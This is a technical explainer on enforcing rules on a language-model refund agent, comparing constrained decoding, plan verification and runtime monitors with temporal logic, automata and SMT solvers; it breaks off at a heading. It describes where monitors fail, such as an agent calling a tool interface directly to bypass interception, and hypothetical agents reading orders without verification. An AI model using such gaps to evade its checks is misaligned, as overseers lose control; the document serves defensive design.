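# Checking an AI agent's norms during generation, before execution or at each action

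## The three places to check an agent's norms

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order or paying out money, and ordinary programs carry them out. Because a wrong action can leak data or cost money, the people who deploy an agent usually want it to follow norms, which are rules that oblige, forbid or permit certain conduct. They can write the norms into the model's instructions, which leaves compliance to the model. They can also write each norm as a formula and have a separate program check the agent's behaviour against it. That program can check the model's output while the model is still writing it (constrained decoding), a finished plan before any of it runs (pre-execution verification), or each action just before it takes effect (runtime enforcement).

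Consider an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. It has six tools: `verify_identity`, `read_order`, `issue_refund`, `notify_customer`, `report_breach` and `close_case`. The shop imposes four norms.

- N1: the agent must not read an order before identity verification succeeds.
- N2: a refund may go only to the original payment method or to a gift card.
- N3: after every refund, the agent must notify the customer before the case ends.
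- N4: if the agent read an order without valid verification, it must report the breach.

The first two rules are nearly the same as rules in the policy of a retail benchmark that Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*. One of the benchmark's scripted customers insists on a refund to PayPal for an order paid by credit card.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which the developer's program sends the model a message and a list of tools, and the model replies with a structured request that names a tool and its arguments. The program, not the model, then runs the tool and sends back the result. The loop repeats until the model replies without a tool request, normally because it has a final answer. Kamath and colleagues split the same loop into five transitions called infer, invoke, execute, feedback and terminate.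 Only "execute" changes anything in the shop's database, so a check meant to prevent harm has to act before it.

1. The model writes a plan or a tool call, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Constrained decoding works here, by blocking or down-weighting tokens that would break a norm. It has an unfinished text to go on, for instance an `issue_refund` call with the payment method still missing.
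2. The model finishes a plan for the whole case. Pre-execution verification works here. It has every intended action in order but no results, since nothing has run.
3. The program is about to pass one call to a tool. Runtime enforcement works here. It has the complete call, the record of what really happened so far and the current state of the database, but not the calls that the model will propose later.
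4. The tool runs and its result returns to the model. An agent with a plan goes on to its next planned call, at step 3; an agent without one goes back to step 1.

An agent that follows the plain loop skips step 2. It picks each call after it gets the result of the previous one, so it never has a complete plan. Pre-execution verification therefore requires building an agent that commits to a plan.

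Step 3 also requires the call to pass through a program that the shop controls. With Anthropic's models, the six refund tools meet this requirement because they run in the developer's own code. A few built-in tools, such as web search and code execution, do not, because they run on Anthropic's servers and have usually finished by the time the developer's program receives the response. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a prospective mode, which intercepts actions, from a retrospective mode, which reads logs afterwards and can raise an alarm but cannot prevent anything. A company that gets only logs from an outside agent service can use only the retrospective mode. The paper also warns that an agent able to run code might call a tool's interface directly, bypassing the interception. The check therefore covers every action only if the system is built to route every action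 through it.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions drawn from the agent's tools, each paired with the state before it runs. Some agents use a graph with branches instead. A trace is the record of the actions the agent actually took, rather than those it intended. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records each step of a trace as a tool name, the arguments, the result and the position in the sequence. A prefix is the trace so far.

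Kamath and colleagues also include in each step the relevant state of the tools just before the call. This helps with N2, for example, because judging a refund requires knowing how the customer originally paid. That fact may be in the order database without ever having appeared in the agent's inputs or outputs.

### The norms as formulas

N2 concerns a single action, but the other three norms concern order in time. A common language for such rules is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, which De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out in detail. A formula is true or false at a given step of a trace, and a trace satisfies the formula if it is true at the first step. Besides "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), the language has operators that refer to later steps:

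- `X a` (next): there is a next step, and a holds there.
- `F a` (eventually): a holds now or at some later step of the trace.
- `G a` (always): a holds now and at every later step.
- `a U b` (until): b holds now or later, and a holds at every step before that.
- `a W b` (weak until): the same, except that b may never come, in which case a holds to the end.

In the three-step trace verify, read, close, the formulas `X read`, `F close` and `G ¬refund` are all true at the first step. At the last step, `X` applied to any formula is false because there is no next step.

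People who know the older logic over infinite traces can misread formulas on finite ones. On an infinite trace, "always eventually notify" requires notifications to recur forever. On a finite trace, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out, the same formula requires only that the last step be a notification, so a case that ends with `close_case` can never satisfy it.

For the refund agent, let `read`, `refund`, `notify`, `report` and `close` each hold at a step where the agent makes that call. Let `verified` hold where `verify_identity` returns success for the customer who owns the order, and let `to_original` and `to_gift_card` describe where a refund goes. Each step contains one call, and each case concerns one order. The norms then become:

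```
N1   ¬read W verified
N2   G( refund → (to_original ∨ to_gift_card) )
N3   G( refund → (¬close U notify) )
N4   ¬( ¬verified U (read ∧ ¬F report) )
```

N1 needs the weak until. With the strong until, the agent would be in breach if a customer gave up before verifying, even though the agent had read nothing. N3 needs the strong until because the notification has to come. N4 is the hardest to read. It forbids the agent from reading an order unless a verification comes before the reading or a report comes after it.

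Some people find N1 and N4 easier when phrased in terms of the past, as "whenever the agent reads an order, verification has already happened". A pure-past version of LTLf works this way. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) contrasts LTLf, whose formulas apply from the start of the trace, with the pure-past version, whose formulas apply from its end, which at run time is the present moment.

| Trace | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
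|---|---|---|---|---|
| verify (success), read, refund to card, notify, close | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| verify (success), read, refund to card, close | holds | holds | broken | holds |
| read, report, close | broken | holds | holds | holds |
| read, verify (success), refund to PayPal, notify, close | broken | broken | holds | broken |
| verify (success), read, refund to card (case still open) | holds so far | holds so far | undecided | holds so far |

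In every row, the customer originally paid by card. The last row is a prefix. N3 creates a follow-up obligation, so an agent that has not yet notified anyone has not broken any norm while the case is still open.

These formulas fix details that the English leaves open, sometimes in ways the shop would not want. Two refunds followed by one notification satisfy N3. If the shop wants a message for each refund, the formula must match refund numbers, which requires variables that range over data in the trace. The language of Elkoussy and Perez has such variables. The payment rule that Kamath and colleagues formalise has a similar gap. The written policy allows an *existing* gift card, while their formula accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". Unless another part of the system checks that the card exists, the formula is looser than the policy.

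N4 raises an older question, whether temporal logic suits norms at all. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) argues that norms differ from other constraints because an agent can break them without contradiction and a later act can make up for the breach. His example is a fictional privacy act that forbids collecting personal data without a court order, but excuses a collector who destroys the data unread. The act also forbids collecting medical data unless the collector is permitted to collect personal data. He translates "permitted" as "will eventually happen", and the resulting formulas are true of a collector who breaks the medical rule.

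Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in that translation. They write three ordinary temporal formulas that sort every possible run into fully compliant, weakly compliant (a breach, later compensated) or violating. This reply seems sufficient for a checker, which sorts traces. In the refund case, a trace that satisfies N1 is fully compliant on this point, one that breaks N1 but satisfies N4 is weakly compliant, and one that breaks both is violating.

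Governatori's point still constrains the design, because any trace that satisfies N1 also satisfies N4. If the shop joined its four norms with "and", N4 would add nothing. The checker has to keep the norms separate and continue tracking N4 after N1 has failed. Alechina and colleagues also remark that a real norm would put a time limit on the compensating act. N4 has none, so a report at the last step satisfies it.

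### Automata and solvers

Programs mostly use two tools to evaluate these formulas. One is the finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a trace step by step. For N1, the states "not verified", "verified" and "violated" are enough. The machine starts in "not verified". From there, a successful verification moves it to "verified" and a read moves it to "violated", and it stays in either state once it gets there. Any other call leaves it where it is. "Not verified" and "verified" are accepting states, meaning that a trace that ends in either one satisfies the norm. N3 also takes three states: "nothing owed", "notification owed" and "violated". A refund moves the machine to "notification owed", a notification moves it back to "nothing owed", and closing the case while a notification is owed moves it to "violated". Only "nothing owed" is accepting.

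Every LTLf formula has such a machine, which accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula; *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) gives the full definition. A checker that uses the machine doesn't have to reread the trace at each step, because the current state records everything about the past that is relevant to the norm. However, the machine can be too large to build easily. According to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023), its size can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The machines for short norms like the four above are tiny, but the machine for a long conjunction of norms may not be. Automata can also express slightly more than LTLf. The standard example is the requirement that a trace have an even number of steps, which no LTLf formula can express.

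Automata work well for checking the order of actions but poorly for checking data. The machine for N1 needs three states because only three situations matter, but no short list of states covers every amount, account and payment method. For these, a checker can use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements about numbers, strings and other data can all be true together. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* (Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues, 2025) begins with a puzzle in which Alice in 10 years will be twice as old as Bob is now, and Bob in 22 years will be twice as old as Alice is now. The solver returns "sat", for satisfiable, with the solution that Alice is 18 and Bob is 14. If no solution exists, it returns "unsat".

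For the customer who wants PayPal, the checker gives the solver N2 and the facts that the original method is a credit card and the proposed method is PayPal. The solver returns "unsat", so the checker refuses the call.

A solver can also prove that a conclusion must hold. Barrett and colleagues explain that one asserts the assumptions together with the *negation* of the conclusion, and "unsat" means that the conclusion follows. This is useful before execution, when some values are still unknown. Suppose a plan includes the step "refund to whatever method the order record shows". The checker lets x stand for the unknown method and asserts that the original method and the refund method both equal x, and that the refund breaks N2. The solver returns "unsat", so this step obeys N2 whatever the record contains.

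### Criteria for comparing the placements

A check is sound if no violating behaviour gets past it. Soundness applies only to the formula being checked and the actions the check covers, so a perfect check of N1 offers no protection if the agent can open the order database by another route. A check is complete if it refuses no compliant behaviour. If the check also steers the agent, completeness also requires that the agent find a compliant plan whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a check that refuses every call is sound.

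Delay is the time and computation that checking adds. Checking during generation adds it at every token, checking before execution adds it once, for the plan, and checking at each action adds it at every action. A customer waiting in a chat notices some of these delays more than others.

Plan quality concerns whether the agent still does its job. Dantas and colleagues measure it with the safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly and without violating any norm. A refund agent that refuses every request violates no norm but scores zero on every case where a refund was due.

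A check's verdict can be out of date by the time the agent acts, so it matters whether the check can respond to changes in the world. Between the check and a refund, for example, the customer may cancel the order or a colleague may pay the money back.

The last criterion, reach over several steps, is whether a check at one step accounts for what the norms will require at later steps. If the notification service is down, a refund that satisfies N1 and N2 can still leave the agent unable to satisfy N3. This is a dead end, a state the agent can reach without violating a norm but cannot continue from without violating one.

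Real systems often mix the placements. Elkoussy and Perez apply the same formulas to finished traces and, when the trace so far is enough to decide them, to each call before it runs. In Kamath and colleagues' system, a grammar constrains the tool call as the model writes it, and a solver then checks the completed call against the real trace before anything executes. The system therefore combines constrained decoding with runtime enforcement, though Dantas and colleagues classify it as runtime checking.

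## Which norms each kind of check can decide

The four norms differ in when a breach becomes certain. An agent that reads an order before verification has broken N1 at that call, whatever it does next. An agent that has issued a refund but not yet notified the customer can still comply with N3. This difference limits what any check can decide, whether it runs during generation, before execution or at each action.

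### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give the standard definitions. They treat a property as the set of executions that comply with it. Write σ for an execution, σ[..i] for its first i steps, α for any finite beginning and β for any continuation:

```
safety:    for every σ outside P there is an i such that,
           for every β, σ[..i]β is outside P

liveness:  for every α there is a β such that αβ is in P
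```

Informally, a safety property forbids a "bad thing" that happens at an identifiable point and that nothing can repair. A liveness property requires a "good thing" that can still happen, whatever has happened so far in the execution. Alpern and Schneider defined both for infinite executions, but the definitions also apply to refund cases if executions and continuations are finite.

N1 and N2 are safety properties. N4 is a liveness property, because a report at the end can repair any unfinished trace. N3 is not a liveness property, because nothing can repair the trace if the agent closes the case while it still owes a notification. It is not a safety property either, because if the agent stops right after a refund, the trace breaks N3, but one more call would have repaired it.

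Alpern and Schneider prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Since `a U b` means the same as `a W b` together with `F b`, N3 splits like this:

```
N3a   G( refund → (¬close W notify) )     safety
N3b   G( refund → F notify )              liveness
```

A checker can enforce N3a by refusing the `close_case` call. But when an agent breaks N3b by issuing a refund and then doing nothing, it makes no further call that the checker could refuse.

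### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

A checker that runs alongside the agent can judge only a prefix of the run. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, use three verdicts for this case. A formula is false if no continuation of the prefix satisfies it, true if every continuation does, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that two verdicts would mislead, and their example, "not p until init", has almost the same form as N1. If p comes first, the formula is false whatever follows, and if init comes first, it is true whatever follows. Until one of them happens, the verdict is inconclusive.

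The monitors give a verdict at the shortest prefix that determines whether the norm is met or violated, so no correct monitor could give one sooner. They also tend to be small. Almost all the monitors for a well-known collection of real specifications had fewer than 100 states and transitions combined, so the doubly exponential worst case is less worrying for ordinary norms.

Three verdicts are still too coarse for N3. "Inconclusive" covers both an agent that owes nothing and an agent that owes a notification, and a checker deciding whether to allow `close_case` needs to tell them apart. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) uses four verdicts instead. As *Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* (2022) explains, a program can read them off the norm's automaton by checking whether the current state is accepting and which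 states are reachable from it:

- Holds for good: the state is accepting, and so is every state reachable from it. N1's "verified" is one.
- Holds for now: the state is accepting, but a non-accepting one is reachable. N1's "not verified" and N3's "nothing owed" are like this.
- Unmet for now: the state is not accepting, but an accepting one is reachable, as in N3's "notification owed".
- Broken for good: neither the state nor any state reachable from it is accepting. Both automata have such a state, "violated".

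When the trace ends, "holds for now" becomes "satisfied" and "unmet for now" becomes "broken". The table shows both automata running over two traces, with no checker intervening.

| Trace | Event | N1 afterwards | N3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | verify (fails) | not verified: holds for now | nothing owed: holds for now |
| A | read | violated: broken for good | nothing owed: holds for now |
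| A | verify (success) | violated: broken for good | nothing owed: holds for now |
| B | verify (success) | verified: holds for good | nothing owed: holds for now |
| B | read | verified: holds for good | nothing owed: holds for now |
| B | refund to card | verified: holds for good | notification owed: unmet for now |
| B | agent stops | satisfied | broken |

A checker could have prevented the breach in trace A. Before passing on `read_order`, it would have worked out that the call leads to the state "violated" and refused it. It can't work out the next state for `verify_identity` in advance, because that depends on the call's result, but neither result would break N1.

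In trace B, no call changes N3 to "violated". The refund changes it to "unmet for now", but every refund in a fully compliant case does the same, so a checker that refused calls that leave N3 unmet for now would refuse all refunds. The agent breaches N3 when it stops. Elkoussy and Perez's system therefore waits until the trace is finished to check norms that no prefix can refute.

Separate automata can also miss a conflict between norms. Suppose the shop adds a rule against messaging customers who have opted out, and a customer opts out just after a refund. N3 is unmet for now and the new rule holds for now, so neither automaton reports a breach, even though no continuation satisfies both. An automaton built for the two norms together reports "broken for good" at the opt-out. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* uses this kind of combined automaton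 to detect conflicts early. Here the checker cannot prevent the conflict, because it cannot refuse the customer's opt-out, but early detection lets the shop bring in a person at once.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

The simplest way for a monitor to intervene is to halt the agent. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce this way. Its monitors watch each step of a program and stop it just before a step that would break the policy. They have no information about the program's future steps or its other possible runs.

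Schneider's result is that such monitors enforce only safety properties. The argument has three parts:

1. The monitor has a single run in front of it, so it can enforce only policies that judge each run separately.
2. The run may end at any moment, so the monitor has to prevent every prefix that breaks the policy as it stands, even if a later step would have repaired it.
3. The monitor can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

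A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. N3 fails the second condition, because a trace that ends in a refund breaks it.

Schneider represents each enforceable policy as a security automaton, which has no transition for a forbidden step. The monitor halts the program when the automaton cannot move. In one example that closely resembles N3, after a customer pays for a service, the automaton allows the provider no action except delivering it. The automaton cannot prevent the provider from stopping and keeping the money, because guaranteed service is not a safety property. The shop could write a similar rule that refuses every call after a refund except `notify_customer`. This rule is stricter than N3a and makes it harder for the agent to move on to other work, but the agent can still stop without notifying the customer.

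Some safety properties can't be enforced by halting the agent either. Suppose the shop requires the notification within 24 hours of the refund. This is a safety property, since a breach is evident once the 24 hours have passed. But a monitor can't prevent the breach by halting the agent, because time keeps passing. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds, and adds that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts execution steps instead. By the same reasoning, the shop's monitor can enforce "no more than three other calls between a refund and its notification", though an agent that stops after two calls complies without ever notifying the customer.

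The clock is one of several things a monitor can observe but not control. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (Khoury and Hallé, 2015) arranges actions by how much control the monitor has over them, and derives which properties it can enforce as a result. In the refund case, the monitor can refuse any call that passes through the shop's program, and it can make some calls itself, such as `notify_customer`. It can only observe a customer's cancellation or a web search that runs on the model provider's servers. Before relying on a monitor for a norm, the shop should therefore check that every way of breaching the norm includes an action the monitor can stop or pre-empt.

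### Suppressing, inserting and delaying actions

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, study the edit automaton, a stronger kind of monitor that can suppress an action or insert one of its own. They require it to be sound, so that its output always complies, and transparent, so that it preserves the meaning of any run that already complies. Transparency matches the part of completeness that concerns refusing compliant behaviour.

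With these powers, a monitor can delay actions until it is safe to release them. To enforce N3, it would work as follows:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund`. The monitor holds the call back and lets the agent carry on as if the refund had gone out.
2. The agent calls `notify_customer`. The refund followed by the notification satisfies N3, so the monitor now releases both calls in order.
3. If the agent stops before notifying, the monitor never releases the refund. The customer gets no money, but N3 holds.

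Ligatti and colleagues compare this to a database transaction, which takes effect as a whole or not at all. They report that, if every run ends, edit automata can enforce any property that a program can decide, provided a run with no actions satisfies it. In theory, this covers all four of the shop's norms.

Runs that never end are harder to handle. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens, but always opens another before closing the previous one. Some resource is always open, so the monitor can never release the actions it is holding. An agent that served all customers in one endless trace could cause the same problem if it always issued the next refund before sending the previous notification. The shop avoids this by treating each case as a separate trace.

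Pre-execution verification works much like an edit automaton that holds back a whole plan. No action takes effect until the verifier has checked all of them, so it can reject a plan that issues a refund without a notification before any money moves. But it shares the edit automaton's main weakness, which is that it must decide without the results of the actions it holds back.

### When the agent needs the result

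Delaying an action works only if the agent can continue without its result, a limit that Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and wait for a reply before deciding whether to allow the email, because the recipient must receive it before replying.

A refund agent needs the result of `issue_refund`, either a confirmation or an error, before it can write a truthful notification. If the monitor holds the refund back until after verification, the agent waits indefinitely unless the monitor invents a result. An invented confirmation could lead the agent to tell the customer about a refund that the payment provider later rejects. Delaying `read_order` would be worse, because the monitor would have to invent the order.

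Ligatti and Reddy (2010), in *A Theory of Runtime Enforcement, with Results*, describe a more realistic monitor, the mandatory results automaton, which must deal with each action and its result before the program moves on. In their slides on the theory, even a program that reads an input and prints it is outside the edit-automaton model, because that model has no results. They place the new monitor between the other two. It can do more than halt a program, but it can't postpone its decisions indefinitely as an edit automaton can. Reddy (2009), in *Program Monitoring in a Mandatory-results Model*, shows that such monitors enforce every safety policy and some liveness policies.

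In one of their examples, a program asks to shut the computer down, and the monitor first shows a confirmation window and passes the request on only if the user agrees. The shop can use the same pattern for N3:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund`, and the monitor passes the call to the payment system.
2. The payment system confirms the refund. The monitor holds back this result and calls `notify_customer` itself.
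3. The notification service confirms the message, and the monitor returns the refund's result to the agent.

The agent then cannot forget the notification, but the customer gets a standard message instead of one written for the case, and the monitor has to catch the duplicate if the agent sends its own. If the notification service fails in step 2, the refund has already gone out and the notification is still required. To avoid that, the check would have to look ahead before allowing the refund, as the checks known as shields do.

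### Preventing a breach and responding to one

In research on multi-agent systems, Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum use "regimentation" to mean making violations impossible. They distinguish it from responding to violations after they happen, for instance with a penalty or a repair. Much of that literature uses "enforcement" for the response, but runtime enforcement as defined here mostly counts as regimentation.

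Both have a place in the refund case. The shop can regiment N1, N2 and N3a by refusing calls. It can regiment N3b only by sending the notification itself. N4 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, meaning that it tells the agent what to do after it has broken another norm, in this case N1. Its automaton needs four states:

- "clean": the agent has not verified the customer and owes no report;
- "report owed, customer not verified";
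- "report owed, customer verified since";
- "settled": the customer is verified and the agent owes no report.

An unverified reading moves the agent from "clean" to the second state, and a report moves it back. If the agent successfully verifies the customer before reporting, it moves to the third state, because it must still report the unverified reading. A report then moves it to "settled". None of the four states is "broken for good", so no single call can establish that the agent has broken N4.

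A developer has at least three reasons to keep N4, even though it looks unnecessary when a checker enforces N1 perfectly. With perfect enforcement, the automaton moves from "clean" to "settled" at the first successful verification and never enters the two states in which a report is owed.

First, the breach may come from outside the checked route, and the shop may learn of it only from the order database's own log.

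Second, the shop may discover the breach later. Suppose verification succeeds on Monday, and on Wednesday the shop learns that the caller was using stolen details. N4 refers to *valid* verification, so Monday's `verified` label was wrong. The checker has to correct the label and rerun the N4 automaton over the trace, and the automaton now ends in "report owed". The checker must have kept the trace to do this, because it can't reconstruct what the agent read from the stored state "settled" alone. "Holds for good" therefore means only that no later *action* can break the norm; a correction to the record can still change the verdict.

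Third, the shop may decide not to block every breach. In Elkoussy and Perez's system, each enforceable rule has a severity level, and the response ranges from a log entry to corrective feedback or a block. The agent can still break any rule below the blocking level, and when it does, a follow-up duty such as N4 applies.

N4 mentions unverified readings explicitly. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* describes a more general method that lets one norm refer to the verdict on another. The shop could write "once N1 is broken for good, a report must follow" without repeating the contents of N1. This version is not quite equivalent to N4, which requires a report after the last unverified reading. N1 breaks only once, so a single report after the first unverified reading satisfies this version. If the agent then makes another unverified reading, only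 N4 requires another report.

Neither version makes the agent file the report. As with N3, the shop can require the report before `close_case`, so that the call can be refused if the report is missing, or it can have the monitor file the report.

### Permissions

Besides its prohibition, N2 contains a permission for the agent to refund to a gift card. No trace can break this permission, because an agent that always refunds to the original card still complies. But a checker can deny it by refusing a gift-card refund that the policy allows. A permission is therefore a requirement on the checker, and corresponds to what Ligatti and colleagues call transparency. The shop can test for it by running compliant traces with gift-card refunds through the check and looking for refusals. Writing the permission as `F refund_to_gift_card` would require the agent to make such a refund in every case, an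 error much like the mistranslation in Governatori's privacy example.

Other permissions are exceptions to a prohibition. Suppose the shop lets the agent read an order without verification when the caller reports a stolen account. Adding a separate formula for this would change nothing, because N1 would still forbid the reading. The exception has to go into N1, which becomes `¬(read ∧ ¬theft_reported) W verified`.

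### Norms about data values

N1 is more complicated than its automaton. An agent that verifies one customer and then reads another customer's order has still called the right tools in the right sequence. Kamath and colleagues' rule for their retail agent therefore also requires that the verified user own the order the agent is about to read. This requirement connects a value in one call's result with a value in another call's arguments, so it can't be checked from tool names alone.

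Norms of this kind may need more than a fixed set of states. If the shop requires a separate notification for each refund, the checker needs a separate copy of N3's automaton for each refund number. Elkoussy and Perez handle "for every" rules by collecting the relevant values from the trace, substituting each into the formula and checking each result. The list of values is only certain to be complete once the trace is finished, so a checker working on a prefix has to start a new copy whenever a new refund appears.

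A cap on the total refunded requires the checker to store a running sum, which can take any value. Schneider's security automata allow this because they may have infinitely many states. Schneider judges that real policies need only modest storage. The cap is easy to enforce in practice. Before each refund, the checker adds the new amount to the sum and compares the result with the price of the order.

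Deciding whether a norm is permanently broken is harder, because the verdict depends on all the continuations that the agent's tools make possible. Suppose the shop and a customer have agreed on 80 euros, and a norm requires the net refund to be exactly 80 euros when the case closes. After a refund of 50 euros, the norm is unmet for now. After a refund of 100 euros, it is permanently broken if the agent cannot reverse a payment, and only unmet for now if it can.

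*Monitoring Arithmetic Temporal Properties on Finite Traces* describes four-verdict monitoring as at least as hard as deciding whether a formula can be satisfied, because on an empty trace "broken for good" means that no trace satisfies the formula. When formulas can compare numbers from different steps, no program can give the right verdict in every case. A shop that only needs to refuse bad refunds can usually make do with an easier check, whether the proposed call breaks a limit now. However, it may sometimes discover late that a formula can no longer be satisfied.

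### Norms that compare several traces

Suppose the agent must not reveal to an unverified caller whether an order number exists. In one trace, the agent replies "I can't find that order". This trace alone doesn't show whether the agent broke the norm, because that depends on whether the agent would reply differently in another trace, where the order exists. A norm that requires the agent to treat customers with equivalent orders equally also depends on more than one trace.

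Schneider uses information flow as an example of a policy that no monitor can enforce by judging runs one at a time. Blocking runs can even create a leak. When all runs are possible, the reply doesn't reveal whether an order exists, because every reply occurs both with and without one. Once some runs are blocked, the reply may be correlated with the order's existence. For example, if the checker refuses calls only when the order exists, a caller can learn from the refusal that it exists.

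The usual solution is to enforce a stricter norm that a monitor can decide from a single trace. The shop could require the agent to give every unverified caller the same fixed reply, whatever number they quote. This prevents the leak through the reply's wording, but an honest customer who mistyped the number gets no help.

If a plan has branches, a pre-execution verifier could compare the branch for an existing order with the branch for a missing one and check that both send the same reply. Schneider notes that analysing a program's text gives information about all its possible runs, which a monitor lacks. The check covers only the plan being verified, since the model might have written a different plan for a different caller. Text analysis and monitoring can also complement each other. According to Ligatti and colleagues, Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett showed that monitors with access to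 a program's source text can enforce strictly more properties than static analysis can.

### Norm types and placements

The type of norm and the placement of the check determine what a checker can decide. At each action, the checker examines one real trace, which is generally easy. Checking a plan without branches is about as easy, except that the results of its actions are not yet available. If the plan has branches, the checker must consider every path. Bauer and colleagues note that, for most logics, checking all the executions of a system is far more complex than checking one.

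| Type of norm | While the model writes | On the finished plan | At each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a single action (N2) | Decides once the model has written the payment method, if the check can look up the order | Decides if the plan names the method or takes it from the order record | Decides for each complete call |
| Order of actions (N1) | Decides for the next call; in a longer plan, ensures only that verification comes first | Decides the order, but not whether verification will succeed, unless the plan branches on the result | Decides for each call |
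| Follow-up obligation (N3) | Can stop the model from ending a plan that lacks the notification | Decides whether the plan includes the notification, not whether the agent will send it | Can refuse `close_case` or send the notification itself; cannot refuse inaction |
| Deadline in clock time | Cannot decide | Can only estimate | Detects the breach when time runs out; can prevent it only by acting earlier |
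| Contrary-to-duty obligation (N4) | Applies once the trace contains a breach | Decides whether a plan made after the breach includes the report | Tracks the duty from the breach onwards; the verdict is final only when the case ends |
| Permission | No trace can break it; the shop tests the check with compliant calls | The same, with compliant plans | The same, with compliant traces |
| Limit on a running total | Decides once the model has written the amount, given the total so far | Decides if the plan fixes or bounds the amounts | Decides for each call, given the total so far |
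| Comparison of several traces | Only through a stricter norm on single traces | Can compare the branches of one plan | Only through a stricter norm on single traces |

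## Constraining the plan while the model writes it

To write each token of a plan, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a small program called the sampler picks one at random according to these probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the probabilities just before the sampler picks, without changing the model itself. A checker works out which tokens can still lead to an acceptable text and sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of permitted and blocked tokens is called the mask. The checker then renormalises the remaining probabilities, which means dividing them by their sum so that they add up to one again.

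### How a grammar becomes a mask

The simplest way to build a mask is to test every token in the vocabulary against the constraint each time the model picks a token. This is slow, since even GPT-2, an old and small model, has 50,257 tokens. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, do most of the testing in advance. They turn a regular expression (a pattern for text) into a finite automaton that reads characters. Then they go through the vocabulary once and record which tokens the automaton can read from each state. During generation, the checker only looks up the entry for the current state, which on average takes the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

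Their example uses a pattern for decimal numbers and a toy vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the mask blocks only `A`. If the model writes `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so the mask allows only `42` and `1` next. If the model writes `1` first, the mask still blocks only `A`.

Regular expressions cannot describe text with unlimited nesting, such as JSON, a bracketed data format common in tool calls. To check such text, the checker needs a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules that can refer to themselves, and an automaton with a stack that records which brackets are still open. Willard and Louf extend their method to these grammars. The model's tokens also don't always match the grammar's units, since one token may contain the end of a tool name and the bracket after it. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) point out in *Flexible and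 Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* that a sound mask has to account for how tokens line up with these units.

### Overhead in a current engine

Agents make masking harder because their grammar keeps changing. Each request may offer different tools, and the name of the chosen tool determines which arguments may follow. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an engine that lets the model write freely until a tag marks the start of a tool call, applies that tool's grammar to the arguments, and then returns to free text. The engine also builds masks on demand and reuses the parts that different grammars share. In one test, each request drew 500 tools at random from a pool of 1,908. The engine could reuse 95.6% of the parts, even though no complete grammar recurred.

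The engine prepares a tool-calling grammar in about 10 milliseconds, while its predecessor, XGrammar, takes more than a second. It then computes each mask in about 13 microseconds on average. In tests with four models of up to 8 billion parameters, total response time stayed within 6% of that of unconstrained generation. This is fast enough for a shop to build a new grammar after every call, which it must do to make `read_order` available only once verification succeeds.

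Masking also makes more calls usable. On a standard test of tool calling, Llama-3.1-70B made the correct call in 45.6% of cases without the engine and 86.4% with it. Li and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the removal of malformed calls. With the mask, every call had the right form, but 13.6% of cases failed. A grammar for the format would also accept a well-formed refund to PayPal, even if a norm forbade it.

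### From allowed tokens to allowed actions

The checker needs two layers because a norm applies to calls, while a mask applies to tokens. A grammar describes the text of a call, and the norm's automaton tracks the sequence of calls. Whenever the model completes a call, the automaton advances and the checker updates the grammar to allow only the calls that the norm now permits.

Suppose the refund agent has not yet verified the customer, so it may call `report_breach` but not `read_order`. If the tokenizer makes `re` the first piece of both names, the mask has to allow `re` and can block `read_order` only at the next piece, `ad`. Blocking `re` would also prevent the permitted call, and waiting for the whole name would be too late to steer the model.

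The mask blocks any token that leads to a state with the verdict "broken for good". *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) uses "dead" for these states and "live" for all others.

Under N3, the model may write `issue_refund` because a notification can still follow. The mask then blocks `close_case` and the token that ends the plan. A runtime monitor has no equivalent of blocking the end token. The model can still keep generating text until it reaches its length limit, unless the checker also counts the remaining tokens.

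How precisely the grammar can enforce N2 depends on whether the order data is available when the model writes its plan. If it is, the shop can write the permitted payment identifiers into the grammar as the only possible values, including only gift cards that exist. The grammar then excludes made-up gift cards, which the formula would let through because it accepts any identifier containing "gift_card". If nobody has read the order yet, the grammar can offer only a placeholder such as "the method on the order record".

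Checking for live states does not rule out the dead end in which the notification service is down, because N3's automaton does not track the state of the tools. To avoid this dead end, the checker would also need a model of what the tools can currently do.

### SELP: temporal rules for robot plans

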